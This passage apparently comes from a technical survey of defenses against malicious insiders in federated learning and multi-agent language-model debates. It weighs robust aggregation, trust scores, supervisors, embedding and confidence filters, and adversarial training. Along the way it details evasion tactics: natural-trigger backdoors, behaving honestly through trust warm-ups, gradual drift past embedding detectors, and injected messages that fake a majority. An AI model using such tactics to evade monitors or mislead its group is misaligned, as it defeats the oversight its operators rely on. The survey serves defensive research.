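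As with capped updates, the damage over many rounds depends on how strongly the honest gradients pull a parameter back toward its best value. Suppose the honest gradients for one parameter have a mean of c × w, where w is the parameter's distance from its best value and c is the strength of the pull. Suppose also that they are spread around this mean as in the five-member example, so an insider can bias the trimmed mean by 0.05 every round. The parameter stops moving when c × w equals 0.05. It ends up 0.05 from its best value if c is 1, and 5 away if c is 0.01, although getting there takes about 100 times as long.

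A backdoor on rare inputs exploits this weak pull, because honest members have few examples that would correct it. In *FAROS*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a 2020 attack that trains on such inputs and keeps the malicious model close to the previous shared one. On small photographs, the backdoor worked on 64 percent of inputs under plain averaging and on 57 percent under MultiKrum. Against model replacement, which relies on an oversized update, MultiKrum cut the success rate from 65 to 3 percent.

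MultiKrum did better against the rare-input attack on handwritten digits, cutting the attack's success rate from 88 to 30 percent. The paper's text and main table disagree on several other results, so small differences between its numbers mean little. The experiments also don't isolate the effect of a single insider.

### Recent backdoors and defenses

Most tests of backdoors use artificial triggers, such as a colored square in the corner of an image. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) used natural-looking ones. In one task, the attackers wanted a hair-color classifier to answer "black" for anyone wearing sunglasses. In the other, they wanted a model to classify a stop sign with a small blue cap above it as a different sign.

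The attackers controlled two of eight participants and took part in every round. They trained their models to distinguish images with the trigger from the same images without it, while penalizing large changes from the shared model. The table shows how often the backdoor worked, in percent. FLAME groups similar updates, rejects outliers, limits the size of the rest and adds noise. FilterFL tries to identify and exclude the part of an update that carries a backdoor.

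| Rule or defense | Hair color, ResNet-18 | Hair color, VGG-16 | Traffic signs, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.3 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 86.5 | 83.6 | 99.4 |
| MultiKrum | 84.5 | 94.5 | 98.4 |
| FLAME | 59.8 | 80.2 | 99.4 |
| FilterFL | 87.8 | 78.1 | 90.0 |

The trimmed mean and MultiKrum gave almost no protection against the disguised updates. When the attackers used the same triggers without disguising their updates, MultiKrum held the success rates to 52, 79 and 63 percent, so the disguise made the attacks more successful. Herath and colleagues report no success rate for a model trained without attackers, so some of the successes may be ordinary mistakes. But the models classified most clean images correctly, so mistakes are unlikely to explain rates this high.

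Two participants in eight is also a larger share than many insiders would control. In another test, with ten participants, the attack succeeded more often as the number of attackers rose from one to four. When there were few attackers, the backdoor worked most often under MultiKrum, and with four it always worked under all three rules tested.

Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026) studied groups that train without a server in *Your Neighbors Know*. In a 16-member network, one attacker's backdoor worked on over 60 percent of inputs on average across the honest members' models, and on over 80 percent for the attacker's direct neighbors.

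The ARGUS defense relies on several neighbors receiving the same malicious update. Each neighbor searches the update for a trigger, a small pattern that would make the model choose a particular answer. If it finds a possible trigger, it asks the sender's other neighbors what they found. Their patterns will be similar if the trigger is real, and different if unusual but honest data caused a false alarm. The neighbor rejects the update only if enough others confirm the pattern.

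In the main tests, two of the 16 members were attackers. On small photographs with very uneven data, the backdoor worked on 78 percent of inputs without a defense, 18 percent under MultiKrum and 7 percent under ARGUS. On two other image collections, both defenses stopped it completely. Biswas and colleagues note that the attackers ignored everyone else's updates, so their models drifted away from the honest ones, and MultiKrum detects that drift. An attacker whose model stayed close to the honest ones, as in Herath and colleagues' experiments, might do better. ARGUS is also designed to find small patterns added to an image, so it might miss a trigger such as a pair of sunglasses.

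The trigger seems to matter for FLAME too. In *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026), four of 20 participants used artificial patches as triggers, and FLAME held the attack's success rate to about 2 percent or less. Herath and colleagues' natural triggers succeeded 60 to 99 percent of the time against the same defense. The tests also used different data, networks and numbers of attackers, so the trigger may not account for the whole gap. Still, a good result against patches is weak evidence that a defense will stop an insider that chooses a natural trigger and shapes its updates to match.

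### What honest members lose

In Abacha and colleagues' tests, FLAME kept attack success rates low by wrongly flagging about 32 percent of honest participants, or five of the 16. A version of another defense, Snowball, flagged 88 percent, leaving about two honest participants in each round. On a set of photographs with 100 categories, the shared model's accuracy was 70 percent under plain averaging, 57 percent with FLAME and 45 percent with Snowball.

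Abacha and colleagues propose FedSurrogate, a defense that looks for suspicious updates in the layers where participants disagree most, then checks each suspect's record over earlier rounds before confirming it as malicious. It replaces those layers in a confirmed suspect's update with the ones from a similar trusted participant, rather than discarding the whole update. FedSurrogate kept backdoor success at or below about 2 percent, had an accuracy of 67 percent, and flagged only 1 to 9 percent of honest participants. None of the attacks was tailored to this defense.

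ARGUS reduces the harm to honest members by having members check their suspicions with neighbors. When members acted on their own suspicions alone, they rejected 82 percent of all updates under very uneven data. With confirmation from neighbors, they rejected 14 percent, about as many as if they had known who the attackers were.

Members with unusual data, like the HIV care site in Haiti, are probably the ones that lose influence. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue that in areas such as content moderation, where no correct answer can settle a dispute, removing outliers can mean ignoring the views of minorities.

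The example with four zeros and a 1 shows that no rule can fully avoid this. If n − f members agree, a robust rule must return their answer, whatever the remaining f contribute. With f set to 4 in a group of 20, four honest members with a shared view have no effect when the other 16 agree, even if the group contains no insider. Before choosing f, a designer should look for the smallest group of honest members whose data differ from everyone else's. If that group has no more than f members, a rule that uses only the contributions can't guarantee both protection from insiders and influence for the minority.

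Setting f too low is more dangerous. Suppose two insiders send 100 to the four honest members of the earlier example, but the group sets f to 1. The trimmed mean removes one 100 and the honest 0.9, then averages the remaining values to get 25.8. Setting f too high may appear harmless if a test measures only agreement. Anand and Pappas set f to 6 when they applied trimming to a group of language models with at most four dishonest members. The honest models agreed in every run, but the test counted any common number as a success, so it couldn't show whose views the filter had removed.

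### Robust rules and private updates

All of these rules compare individual contributions, but secure aggregation shows the server only their sum. An operator that wants both can build the rule into the cryptographic protocol, which takes more computation, or divide the members into groups. With groups, the server sees each group's sum and takes the median of the group averages. Chen and colleagues proposed a similar grouping in 2017 to limit the influence of Byzantine members, and Yin and colleagues point out that it fails if every group contains a Byzantine member.

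Suppose 70 hospitals form seven groups of ten. One insider can spoil only one of the seven group averages, and it would take four insiders in four different groups to control their median. But each hospital's update is hidden among ten instead of 70. Larger groups would hide each update better but leave fewer averages to compare. With five groups of 14, three insiders in different groups could control the median.

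## Protecting a debate: filters, trust scores and training against persuasion

Trimming works on values that a group can put in order, such as the parameters of a model update or numbers that language models exchange. When the models exchange arguments instead, a defense needs another way to decide which messages to trust more.

### Trimming numbers before the model reads them

Anand and Pappas filtered the proposals that each honest model saw. Fifteen honest copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50 while insiders tried to prevent agreement. In each round, the filter removed the f highest and f lowest proposals. Each model then chose its next number freely, without having to follow an averaging formula.

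With two insiders and no filter, the honest models agreed in zero to eight of ten runs, depending on how much randomness the experimenters allowed in the models' answers. With the filter, they agreed in all ten runs at every level of randomness. When there was no attack, the filter did not reduce agreement, and with f set to 6 it raised agreement from six of ten runs to all ten.

The insiders were easy to filter out. Some were instructed to push toward the top of the range and others toward the bottom, and none were told about the filter. The filter kept working even with more insiders than the 3f + 1 limit allows, which shows how far these insiders were from the worst case. Anand and Pappas point out that an insider could evade the filter by proposing values inside the honest range.

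Ju and colleagues ran a harder test in the game where members try to gather at one position. Each honest member ignored the highest and lowest of the three positions it received, along with the accompanying messages. Agreement rose from 30.4 to 66.1 percent against an insider that moved at random, but only from 14.0 to 23.3 percent against the trained insider.

### Confidence that the sender reports

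If answers have no order, a group can give more weight to its more confident members. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose one such method, CP-WBFT, in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent Systems*. Each member gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. Members then adopt the answer of any neighbor more confident than themselves. The group chooses the answer with the highest average confidence and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

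In one example, two members answer 1 with confidences of 0.4 and 0.6, and a third answers 2 with a confidence of 0.8. The average confidence is 0.5 for answer 1 and 0.8 for answer 2, so the group answers 2. This is useful if the third member knows more than the others. But an insider that always claims a confidence of 1 can get its answer chosen in the same way, and no honest member can claim a higher confidence.

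Zheng and colleagues report that the method works even when six of seven members are malicious. On ten math questions, the group's answer was right 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the network. But 59 to 70 percent of the members' first answers were correct before any exchange, and the one honest member gave only 14 percent of all first answers. The "malicious" members must therefore have answered most questions correctly. On ten safety questions, the group was right only 20 to 40 percent of the time.

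A second version trains a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer is correct, rather than relying on what members say about themselves. The group then got every question right in both sets. However, the operator needs access to the internals of every member, including the insider. Zheng and colleagues had also picked questions that strong models did well on and weak models did badly on, which makes it easier to tell good answers from bad ones.

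### Scoring by the receiver

A receiver can instead judge each message for itself. In Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), which Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, developed for this purpose, each member

1. answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1;
2. scores every answer it receives on the same scale;
3. sets aside the answers that score lower than its own, and discards up to f of them, starting with the lowest;
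4. writes a new answer after reading the rest, with their scores.

Lee and colleagues compared SAC with CP-WBFT in groups of seven. Most groups had four strong honest members, two weaker honest members and one insider. The insider gave wrong answers and always claimed a confidence of 1. The last row of the table is for a group with four strong members and three insiders. The figures show the strong members' percentage accuracy before and after six rounds in which every member heard all the others.

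| Problems | Strong model | With CP-WBFT | With SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 hard problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81 → 50 | 81 → 78 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68 → 47 | 68 → 72 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78 → 0 | 74 → 67 |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6-sol | 100 → 10 | 100 → 93 |

CP-WBFT required members to defer to confidence, so a single false claim of certainty reduced the accuracy of every honest member to zero on the AIME problems. Better reasoning didn't protect a member, because it still had to defer. GPT-5.6-sol solved every HMMT problem alone but gave up nine out of ten correct answers in the debate.

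SAC needs more model calls than an ordinary debate. Each member calls its model once at the start and twice in every round, so seven members make 91 calls over six rounds. An ordinary debate of the same length would need 49.

SAC guarantees that if the network is robust enough and no member has more than f unreliable neighbors, every answer a member keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score it gives to a reliable member. But the guarantee covers only scores, so a false answer passes if it convinces the scorer to rate it highly. The insider in these tests only replayed answers from a weaker model and never responded to anyone's argument. Lee and colleagues also warn that an overconfident member can give correct answers low scores, discard them and stay wrong.

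### Trust earned on questions with known answers

Scoring each message separately ignores a member's record. Abedini and colleagues tested trust weights that a system's owner assigns by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows. The owner judges each member only by its first answer, before any discussion. It then attaches the sender's trust weight to every message and instructs the receivers to follow high-trust members instead of the majority.

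The trust-score defense has three versions. In the warm-up version, members first answer ten test questions, and each member's trust score is the square of its accuracy, so a member that gets 80 percent right scores 0.64. The scores then stay fixed. In the sparse version, every member starts at 0.5, and the owner updates the scores on a random fifth of the questions. The third version starts with a warm-up and continues with sparse updates.

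The table shows how often honest members that started with the right answer ended with a wrong one. The adaptive insider knows when the warm-up takes place, answers correctly until it ends, and then attacks.

| Insider and defense | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no defense | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary, sparse | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
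| Ordinary, warm-up | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Adaptive, warm-up | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.46 |
| Adaptive, warm-up and sparse | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The warm-up was the best defense, or tied for best, for every model against an ordinary insider, but it was far worse than no defense against the adaptive one. GPT-OSS-120B went from resisting nearly every attack to giving in to nearly every one, because the owner had told it to trust the insider. Sparse updates undid much of this harm, but with three of the five models the insider still did better than it would have without trust weights.

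A more careful insider might do better still. Because only first answers count toward trust, it could start with the right answer and then pretend to change its mind during the discussion. It could also behave honestly until the one decision it cares about. Abedini and colleagues mention a similar case, an insider that wants to influence only decisions unlike the test questions. The defense also needs questions that members can't distinguish from real work, and an owner who knows the answers. If no one can say which answer is right, as in a choice between suppliers, the owner has nothing to base trust on.

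### An outside supervisor

A supervisor outside the group can remove a suspect before the discussion starts. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added one malicious model to five honest ones, each specialized in a different field. They made the malicious model in four ways: instructing it to behave badly, altering its internal activations as it ran, training it on wrong answers, and using reinforcement learning with the rewards reversed.

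In debates, the four malicious models reduced accuracy on a set of programming problems from 87 percent to between 74 and 78 percent, but accuracy on one set of math problems rose with three of them. None of the models had a target answer, so the experiments measure changes in accuracy and provide little evidence about whether an insider can steer a debate toward a chosen answer.

Yang and colleagues compared two ways of excluding a model. The members could vote on which of them looked suspicious, or an outside model could score everyone's first answers and disable the lowest scorers. The outside model was either a general language model acting as a judge or a reward model, which is trained to rate answers. Outside scoring worked better than voting. Yang and colleagues report that it restored performance to about 95 percent of its original level on average.

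That average includes some failures. In a system that sends each question to a single model instead of holding a debate, one malicious model cut accuracy on programming problems from 89 to 84 percent, and the judge didn't raise it. On math problems, accuracy fell from 58 to 42 percent, and the judge raised it to 61, higher than it had been without a malicious model. The judge must therefore have also improved the choice among honest answers, so a recovery of 95 percent doesn't mean that it caught 95 percent of the malicious models.

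When there is no insider, disabling the lowest scorer removes an honest member, which may be the only one with the relevant specialty. An insider can also avoid this supervisor by giving a good first answer, as it can with trust weights. A supervisor that reads the whole debate would fix that weakness, but it would also read the insider's arguments. The monitor that Ju and colleagues used read the whole debate and identified their insider in only 13 percent of debates.

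### Detectors that compare wording

Other detectors look for messages that are unusual in meaning. They turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Some then adjust these numbers to reflect who is talking to whom. A function scores the result, and the system blocks messages that score below zero.

Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) argue in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* that these detectors looked good in tests because the attackers were obvious. They wrote long, pushy messages, while the honest members wrote short ones about the task. Almost any boundary between two such groups separates them perfectly in training, even one that lies far from the honest messages.

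They define γ as the lowest score of any honest message, and L as the most that the score can change per unit of distance between embeddings. Any message within γ / L of an honest one must then score at least zero and pass. If γ is 2 and L is 4, every message within 0.5 of an honest one passes, whatever it says. Training on obvious attacks can increase γ, which lets a careful insider stray further from honest messages and still pass.

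Zhang and colleagues built three attacks that use this room:

- The insider begins with an ordinary message and shifts toward its target a little in each round, so no single message stands out from the one before.
- It surrounds a short push toward the target with a long, reasonable discussion. The embedding reflects mostly the discussion.
- It provokes disagreement among the honest members. Their messages then spread out, and the insider's no longer looks unusual.

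The second signal they propose is the model's uncertainty while it writes. At each token, a model spreads its probability over many possible continuations, and the spread is wider when the model is unsure. The defense averages this uncertainty over the most uncertain tokens in a message, then blocks uncertain messages or labels them so that readers can discount them. This made groups more robust in their experiments, but both signals weakened over successive rounds as honest members began to repeat what the insider had said, and they weakened faster in densely connected groups. Such a filter is therefore most useful in the first rounds.

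The operator must also be able to read the probabilities from the model that wrote the message. If a member runs on its owner's computers, the operator has to rely on the probabilities the member reports, which creates the same problem as self-reported confidence.

### One trained insider against four defenses

Most of these defenses faced insiders that gave bad answers or followed a short instruction. Ju and colleagues tested three of the filters against the insider they had trained to persuade, in the same debates among three honest models. They had to adapt each one:

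- Since answer options have no order, trimming became a rule about support. Each honest member ignored the one dissenting reply whose answer had the least support among the replies it received.
- For CP-WBFT, the experimenters measured confidence from the probability a model gave to its chosen option, so the insider could not simply claim to be certain. Members ignored anyone less confident than themselves. The experimenters left out the final step that picks the most confident answer.
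- For SAC, a language model scored the replies, and each member ignored at most one that scored below its own.

The fourth defense was adversarial training, which trains the honest models on examples of the attack. The table shows the honest models' accuracy in percent.

| Defense | No attack | Trained insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9 | 25.4 |
| Trimming by support | 68.4 | 46.1 |
| SAC | 68.3 | 36.8 |
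| CP-WBFT | 67.9 | 32.3 |
| Adversarial training | 71.3 | 68.8 |

The filters barely reduced accuracy in debates without an insider, but none restored even half of the accuracy that the attack had removed. Trimming may have done best because it hides the reply with the least support, however good its argument sounds. A lone insider's reply has the least support as long as no honest member shares its answer. But with up to ten options per question, honest members often disagree at the start, and the insider's reply may then have as much support as any other. Trimming would also hide the reply of a lone honest member that happened to be right.

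SAC's weaker result would make sense if the insider's false derivations mislead the scorer. CP-WBFT did worst even though the setup favored it. The experimenters had fixed the insider's answer in advance, so the insider's own model typically gave that answer a low probability, which is the signal the filter is designed to detect. Measured confidence, at least in this form, is therefore not enough to stop a persuasive insider.

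How much a filter harms a group when there is no attack can depend heavily on the task. In the gathering game without an attack, SAC nearly halved agreement, while CP-WBFT raised it from 45.8 to 71.5 percent. Under the trained insider's attack, agreement was about 14 percent with either filter, the same as with no defense. A builder who tested CP-WBFT only on honest groups would have seen a large improvement and might have wrongly concluded that it protects against attacks.

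The debate figures are accuracy rates, so they don't show how often a defended group chose the insider's target. Ju and colleagues also didn't retrain the insider against any of the four defenses.

### How the adversarial training worked

Ju and colleagues first ran their insider against the honest models and recorded what each honest model had read before each reply. They then looked up what the same model had answered in the same round of a debate on the same question without an insider. For each recorded situation, the model wrote four new replies, and eight more if none of the four matched that answer. Replies that matched counted as consistent and the rest as swayed. They then used direct preference optimization to train the model on 5,652 pairs of consistent and swayed replies to prefer the consistent one.

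This procedure never uses the correct answer, so if a member was wrong in the debate without an insider, the training teaches it to stay wrong. But the training compares the member's answer with its answer in the same round of that debate, not with its first answer. If honest peers had corrected the member by the second round, the training rewards the corrected answer. In principle, a model could learn to resist the insider and still listen to honest members.

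The trained models had evidently learned to do more than recognize one insider's style. Their training examples came from an earlier version of the insider, but they resisted both the final version and P-RL, the strongest of the earlier persuaders. Under P-RL's attack, accuracy was 68.1 percent, compared with 42.8 percent without the training.

An obvious next test is to retrain the insider against the hardened models. An attacker could presumably use recorded debates to train a copy of those models, as Ju and colleagues did with the original ones, and practice on it. An adaptive insider can change a result greatly: it turned the trust-weight warm-up from the best defense into one worse than none. Adversarial training has no comparable warm-up to exploit, so there is no particular reason to expect such a severe reversal, but it is unknown how much of the 68.8 percent would remain.

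The defense also requires control over the members' training, which a builder who rents models from a commercial provider may not have. If the members belong to different organizations, each organization would have to take part, and the insider's owner could refuse.

### Resisting persuasion and accepting correction

A model can resist the insider by noticing that its arguments are wrong or by ignoring arguments altogether. Accuracy under attack doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose an assessor tests members on 100 questions where they start out wrong and hear a sound argument for the right answer, and on 100 where they start out right and hear a false argument. These results are invented:

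| Members | Wrong at first, then corrected | Right at first, then misled |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 60 |
| Stubborn after training | 10 | 10 |
| Discerning after training | 60 | 10 |

The stubborn and the discerning members do equally well against the insider and differ only in the first column, which a test of the attack alone would leave out.

The 71.3 percent accuracy without an attack does not rule out stubbornness, even though it is slightly higher than before the training. Honest debate may add only about 1 percentage point to the accuracy of a vote on the first answers, as it did for two of the models that Batra and colleagues tested. Members that ignored each other completely would then lose only about that much, and another effect of the training could easily offset the loss. For example, accuracy might rise even without an insider if training made the member whose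 instructions made it "extremely suggestible" less eager to follow others.

The results for SAC and CP-WBFT show why an assessor should check both whether weaker members improve and whether strong members get worse. On the MATH-500 problems, in a fully connected network, SAC raised the weaker honest members' accuracy from 42 to 55 percent, and the strong members also improved slightly. The weaker members were still accepting correction. In a sparser network, CP-WBFT raised the weaker members' accuracy from 43 to 60 percent, but the strong members' accuracy fell from 69 to 55 percent because they accepted wrong answers.

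Instructing honest members to argue more persuasively may increase resistance without reducing correction as much. Abedini and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often with this instruction. It helped Qwen3-235B, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5 substantially and GPT-5 mini somewhat, but Ministral-3-14B stayed vulnerable. Honest members that argue well can win back a member that the insider has misled, but an honest member that is wrong also becomes more persuasive.

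Several measurements, taken before and after training, would show whether a model has merely become stubborn:

- **Correction rate.** Take questions that the member gets wrong, and have an honest peer present a sound solution. Count how often the member switches to the right answer, and subtract the switches it makes when it reconsiders alone. If this rate falls about as much as the rate at which false arguments mislead it, the training has produced stubbornness.
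- **The same persuader with a true conclusion.** Let the trained insider argue for the right option on half of the questions. A member that rejects it equally often in both halves is responding to the style of the message, or to the fact that someone disagrees, and not to the content.
- **One changed step.** Show the member a correct derivation, then the same derivation with an error in one line and a different result. Length, tone and confidence stay the same, so any difference in how often it switches must come from the content.
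- **Divided information.** Give each member one of several facts that the group needs to find the answer. No member can succeed alone, so a group of stubborn members will fail even if each reasons well.
- **Gain over a vote.** On questions where the first answers differ, compare the vote after an honest debate with a vote on the first answers.

If the last of these gains disappears after training, the builder has little reason to hold the debate. A vote on the first answers needs far fewer calls to the models and gives the insider one vote, with no chance to argue.

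## Limiting one member's influence through the design of the group

Filters, trust scores and supervisors are meant to identify the insider or its messages, but a careful insider can get past them. A group can also limit how much any single member can do, without needing to know which one is dishonest.

### Voting without discussion

Suppose five members vote between two options, and each is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. At least three of them are right, giving a correct majority, 94 percent of the time. If one of the five is an insider that always votes for the wrong option, a correct majority requires at least three of the four honest members to be right, which happens 82 percent of the time.

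In a group of five that decides by majority vote, the insider determines the outcome only when the four honest members split two to two, which happens on 15 percent of questions. In a group of eleven, the ten honest members split evenly on only 2.6 percent. If the members debated before voting, the insider could also create close votes by changing honest members' answers.

The 94 percent figure assumes that members make their mistakes independently. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each member is right on 95 percent of the easy ones and 65 percent of the hard ones. Each member is still right 80 percent of the time, but members now tend to fail on the same questions. The majority's accuracy drops to 88 percent without an insider and 77 percent with one. Almost all the insider's influence is on the hard questions, where the honest members split evenly 31 percent of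 the time.

The formula for effective voters in a group of three extends to a group of n:

effective voters = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations (ρ) between 0.53 and 0.97 among answers from the same model, so five such answers count as only 1.0 to 1.6 independent voters.

Mixing models from different developers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On three sets of questions, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent voters. On one set, their vote was right 72 percent of the time, while independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. When all nine agreed, they were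 still wrong on 9 percent of questions. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

Even with an effective number of two, the insider has one vote in nine, not half the power. With two options, it can decide the outcome only if the other eight votes split evenly. With more options, shared errors can help the insider if honest members make the mistake it wants, but can leave it with little support if it wants a different option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

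In the same test, a vote among 15 models was right 84 percent of the time and the best single model 91 percent. Using the best model alone would therefore have been more accurate, but if that model were the insider, it would decide everything. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same developer or base architecture make more similar errors, which is a reason to choose members from different developers. They are presumably also less likely to share a hidden aim.

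### What a group gives up without debate

A group that votes without debating loses whatever the debate would have added. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared voting alone with debate on seven sets of questions, using five honest copies of a model. The table shows average accuracy in percent, with two rounds of debate.

| Model | One copy alone | Vote of five | Debate, all hear all | Debate through a central agent |
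|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 76.9 | 73.8 | 65.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 60.9 |

Voting did better than debate for both models. For Qwen, the two were about equal on six of the seven sets, and the whole difference came from arithmetic, where voting was right on 99 percent of problems and debate on 76 percent. For Llama, voting did better on five of the seven sets.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model of debate. Each member keeps a count for every option and picks an option with probability equal to its share of the total count. In each round, the member adds the answers it reads, including its own, to its counts. If the right option has an 80 percent share for every member, then on average 80 percent of the answers they read are right. Individual members' shares change during the debate, but the expected share stays at 80 percent, so debate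 doesn't make members more accurate on average.

The model has no insider, but one is easy to add. If one of five members always gives the same wrong answer, and the honest members' starting counts add up to five, the expected share of the right option falls from 80 to 72 percent after one round and to 64 percent after three. It keeps falling toward zero, but ever more slowly, because each new answer is a smaller part of the total.

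A debate also uses more computation than a single vote, so a fair comparison gives both the same number of answers. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) made this comparison with 23 small models. Three copies of a model debating for three rounds averaged 84.4 percent, and a vote over nine independent answers averaged 84.8 percent. The debate processed 3.4 times as much text because members read each other's messages. Debate corrected errors, nearly all of them in the first exchange, but extra independent answers helped as much. If the members supply the extra answers, an insider among three will supply three of the nine, so its share of the votes is still one third.

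Some comparisons slightly favor debate over voting. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found a small average advantage, and Batra and colleagues found one of about 1 percentage point for two models. Giving up debate for voting would lose little compared with the more than 40 points that a debating group lost to the insider Ju and colleagues trained.

Most of these comparisons used small models. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested newer ones, including three versions of GPT-5.6, on 50 opinion questions. In 92 to 97 percent of comparisons, a member's last choice was the same as its first. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment didn't measure accuracy, but a debate that rarely changes anyone's choice can't add much to a vote. None of the members had been trained to persuade the others, so the result doesn't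 show that these models would resist an insider.

### When members hold different facts

Voting fails when no member has enough information to answer alone. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, give the example of a customer who orders one of two equally common types of connector. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Each agent alone can only put the chance of a match at 50 percent. No rule for combining those two estimates can recover the answer, but it is obvious once the agents tell each other the types. In a test with 60 orders, combining the agents' estimates gave the right answer in 44 cases, and sharing the specifications gave it in all 60.

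Agents in such a group can exchange the facts they need without arguing. In Chu and Shen's experiments, agents chose which facts to send and a program copied the values into the message. If the program reads from records that members can't edit, an insider could withhold an important fact but couldn't falsify one or add a persuasive explanation. If a fact comes from only one member, nobody can detect a lie about it. A designer can give important facts to three members, so that two honest members can outvote an insider.

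### Avoiding or duplicating the hub

An insider at the hub of a star network has far more influence than one at a leaf, and adding members barely reduces the hub's influence. In the comparison by Choi and colleagues, debate among honest copies through a central agent was less accurate than a single copy working alone. Removing the hub may therefore not reduce accuracy, but it requires more messages. In a group of six, each round takes 30 messages if every member writes to every other, and 10 if all messages go through a hub.

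If a group needs a hub, its members can take turns in the role. One insider in a group of six would then be the hub for about one decision in six. If the order is fixed, the insider can save its attack for an important decision that falls on its turn, so it is better to choose the hub at random after the question is known. Rotation doesn't reduce the damage the insider can do on its turn, but using several hubs for the same decision can. With two hubs, members notice when the hubs disagree, and with three they can follow the majority. Comparing hubs is simplest when they report numbers or votes, because two honest summaries of a discussion will almost never match word for word.

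In federated learning, a central server coordinates the participants. *Resilient Federated Chain* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2026) divides them into pools that train separately, each with its own coordinator. After each round, the group tests every pool's model on shared validation data and continues with the best one. The table shows the percentage of small photographs (CIFAR-10) that the final model classified correctly when attackers trained on false labels.

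| Design | No attackers | Attackers in one pool | Attackers in every pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server, plain averaging | 97 | 10 | 10 |
| Pools, plain averaging | 96 | 96 | 16 |
| Pools, Krum | 84 | 84 | 84 |

With ten kinds of picture, 10 percent accuracy is no better than guessing. The pools contained the attack as long as at least one pool had no attackers. An insider with one account can't be in every pool, so plain averaging within pools may be enough against it, and the group avoids the loss of accuracy that Krum causes.

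This attack only degraded the model, and the evidence on steering is less clear. With attackers in one pool, a backdoor in a model for handwritten digits worked on 96 percent of inputs under plain averaging and on 79 percent with pools. García-Márquez and colleagues still count this as a successful defense because the model's average error on the backdoor inputs was high, which they take as a sign of low confidence. But when the backdoor works, the model ranks the attacker's label highest of ten, so that label has a probability of at least 10 percent and the error is at most 2.3 on their scale. The average was 5.4, so most of it must have come from the 21 percent of inputs on which the backdoor failed. They don't report a backdoor rate without attackers, so it is hard to tell how much of the 79 percent is due to the attack. The group would also have little reason to reject a model with a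 backdoor after testing it on ordinary images.

### One member, one identity

All of these limits assume that the insider has only one account in the group. In the vote among five, the group is right 82 percent of the time when the insider has one account. If the insider has two, the group is right only when all three honest members are, which happens 51 percent of the time, and an insider with three accounts always wins the vote.

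An insider may not need extra accounts to fake a majority. In *MAD-SPEAR*, Cui and Du (2025) attacked debates among four models by planting instructions in outside material that one of the models read. The compromised model then wrote a message that looked like the work of several members who had all reached the same wrong answer with great confidence. The attack exploits language models' tendency to conform to a majority.

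Accuracy fell from 100 to 27 percent on one set of math problems and from 87 to 47 percent on questions about logical fallacies. The attack worked about as well when only one of six models was compromised. These numbers are rough, since all of them are consistent with tests of just 15 questions. Cui and Du also count every wrong answer as a success for the attacker, so they measured how much the attack lowered the group's accuracy, not how often the group chose the attacker's answer.

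The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the false agreement either, because it has no control in which the compromised model gives the same wrong answer once, in its own name. The attackers also took over the strongest model in the group, and groups without that model did much worse even when nobody attacked them, so some of the lost accuracy must come from losing that model's contributions. Still, Ko and colleagues found that models that resisted one or two dishonest peers gave in to a dishonest majority, so a convincing imitation of a majority is probably dangerous.

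The software that carries the messages can prevent this imitation by attaching the sender's name itself, keeping each member's message in a separate field, and accepting only one answer per member in each round. A member could still claim that others agree with it, but readers could see that the claim came from one source.

Extra accounts are harder to prevent, because each may have valid credentials. The group can tie votes to something hard to duplicate, such as a registered organization, and give all accounts under the same control one shared vote. If a model may have acquired a hidden aim in training, all copies of it should share one vote. Verified identity also makes it harder for an expelled insider to return under another name.

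### Checking contributed work

Recomputing every update is impractical, but a trusted checker can recompute a random sample. If it checks 5 percent of updates, it has a 5 percent chance of catching an insider that sends one false update. That chance rises to 64 percent if the insider sends 20 false updates, and to 95 percent if it sends 60.

Model replacement needs only one oversized update, so spot checks alone are nearly useless against it. A cap on update size forces the insider to spread its attack over many rounds, and each round gives the checker another chance to catch it. The two measures therefore work much better together than either does alone. Members must not know in advance which contributions the checker will pick.

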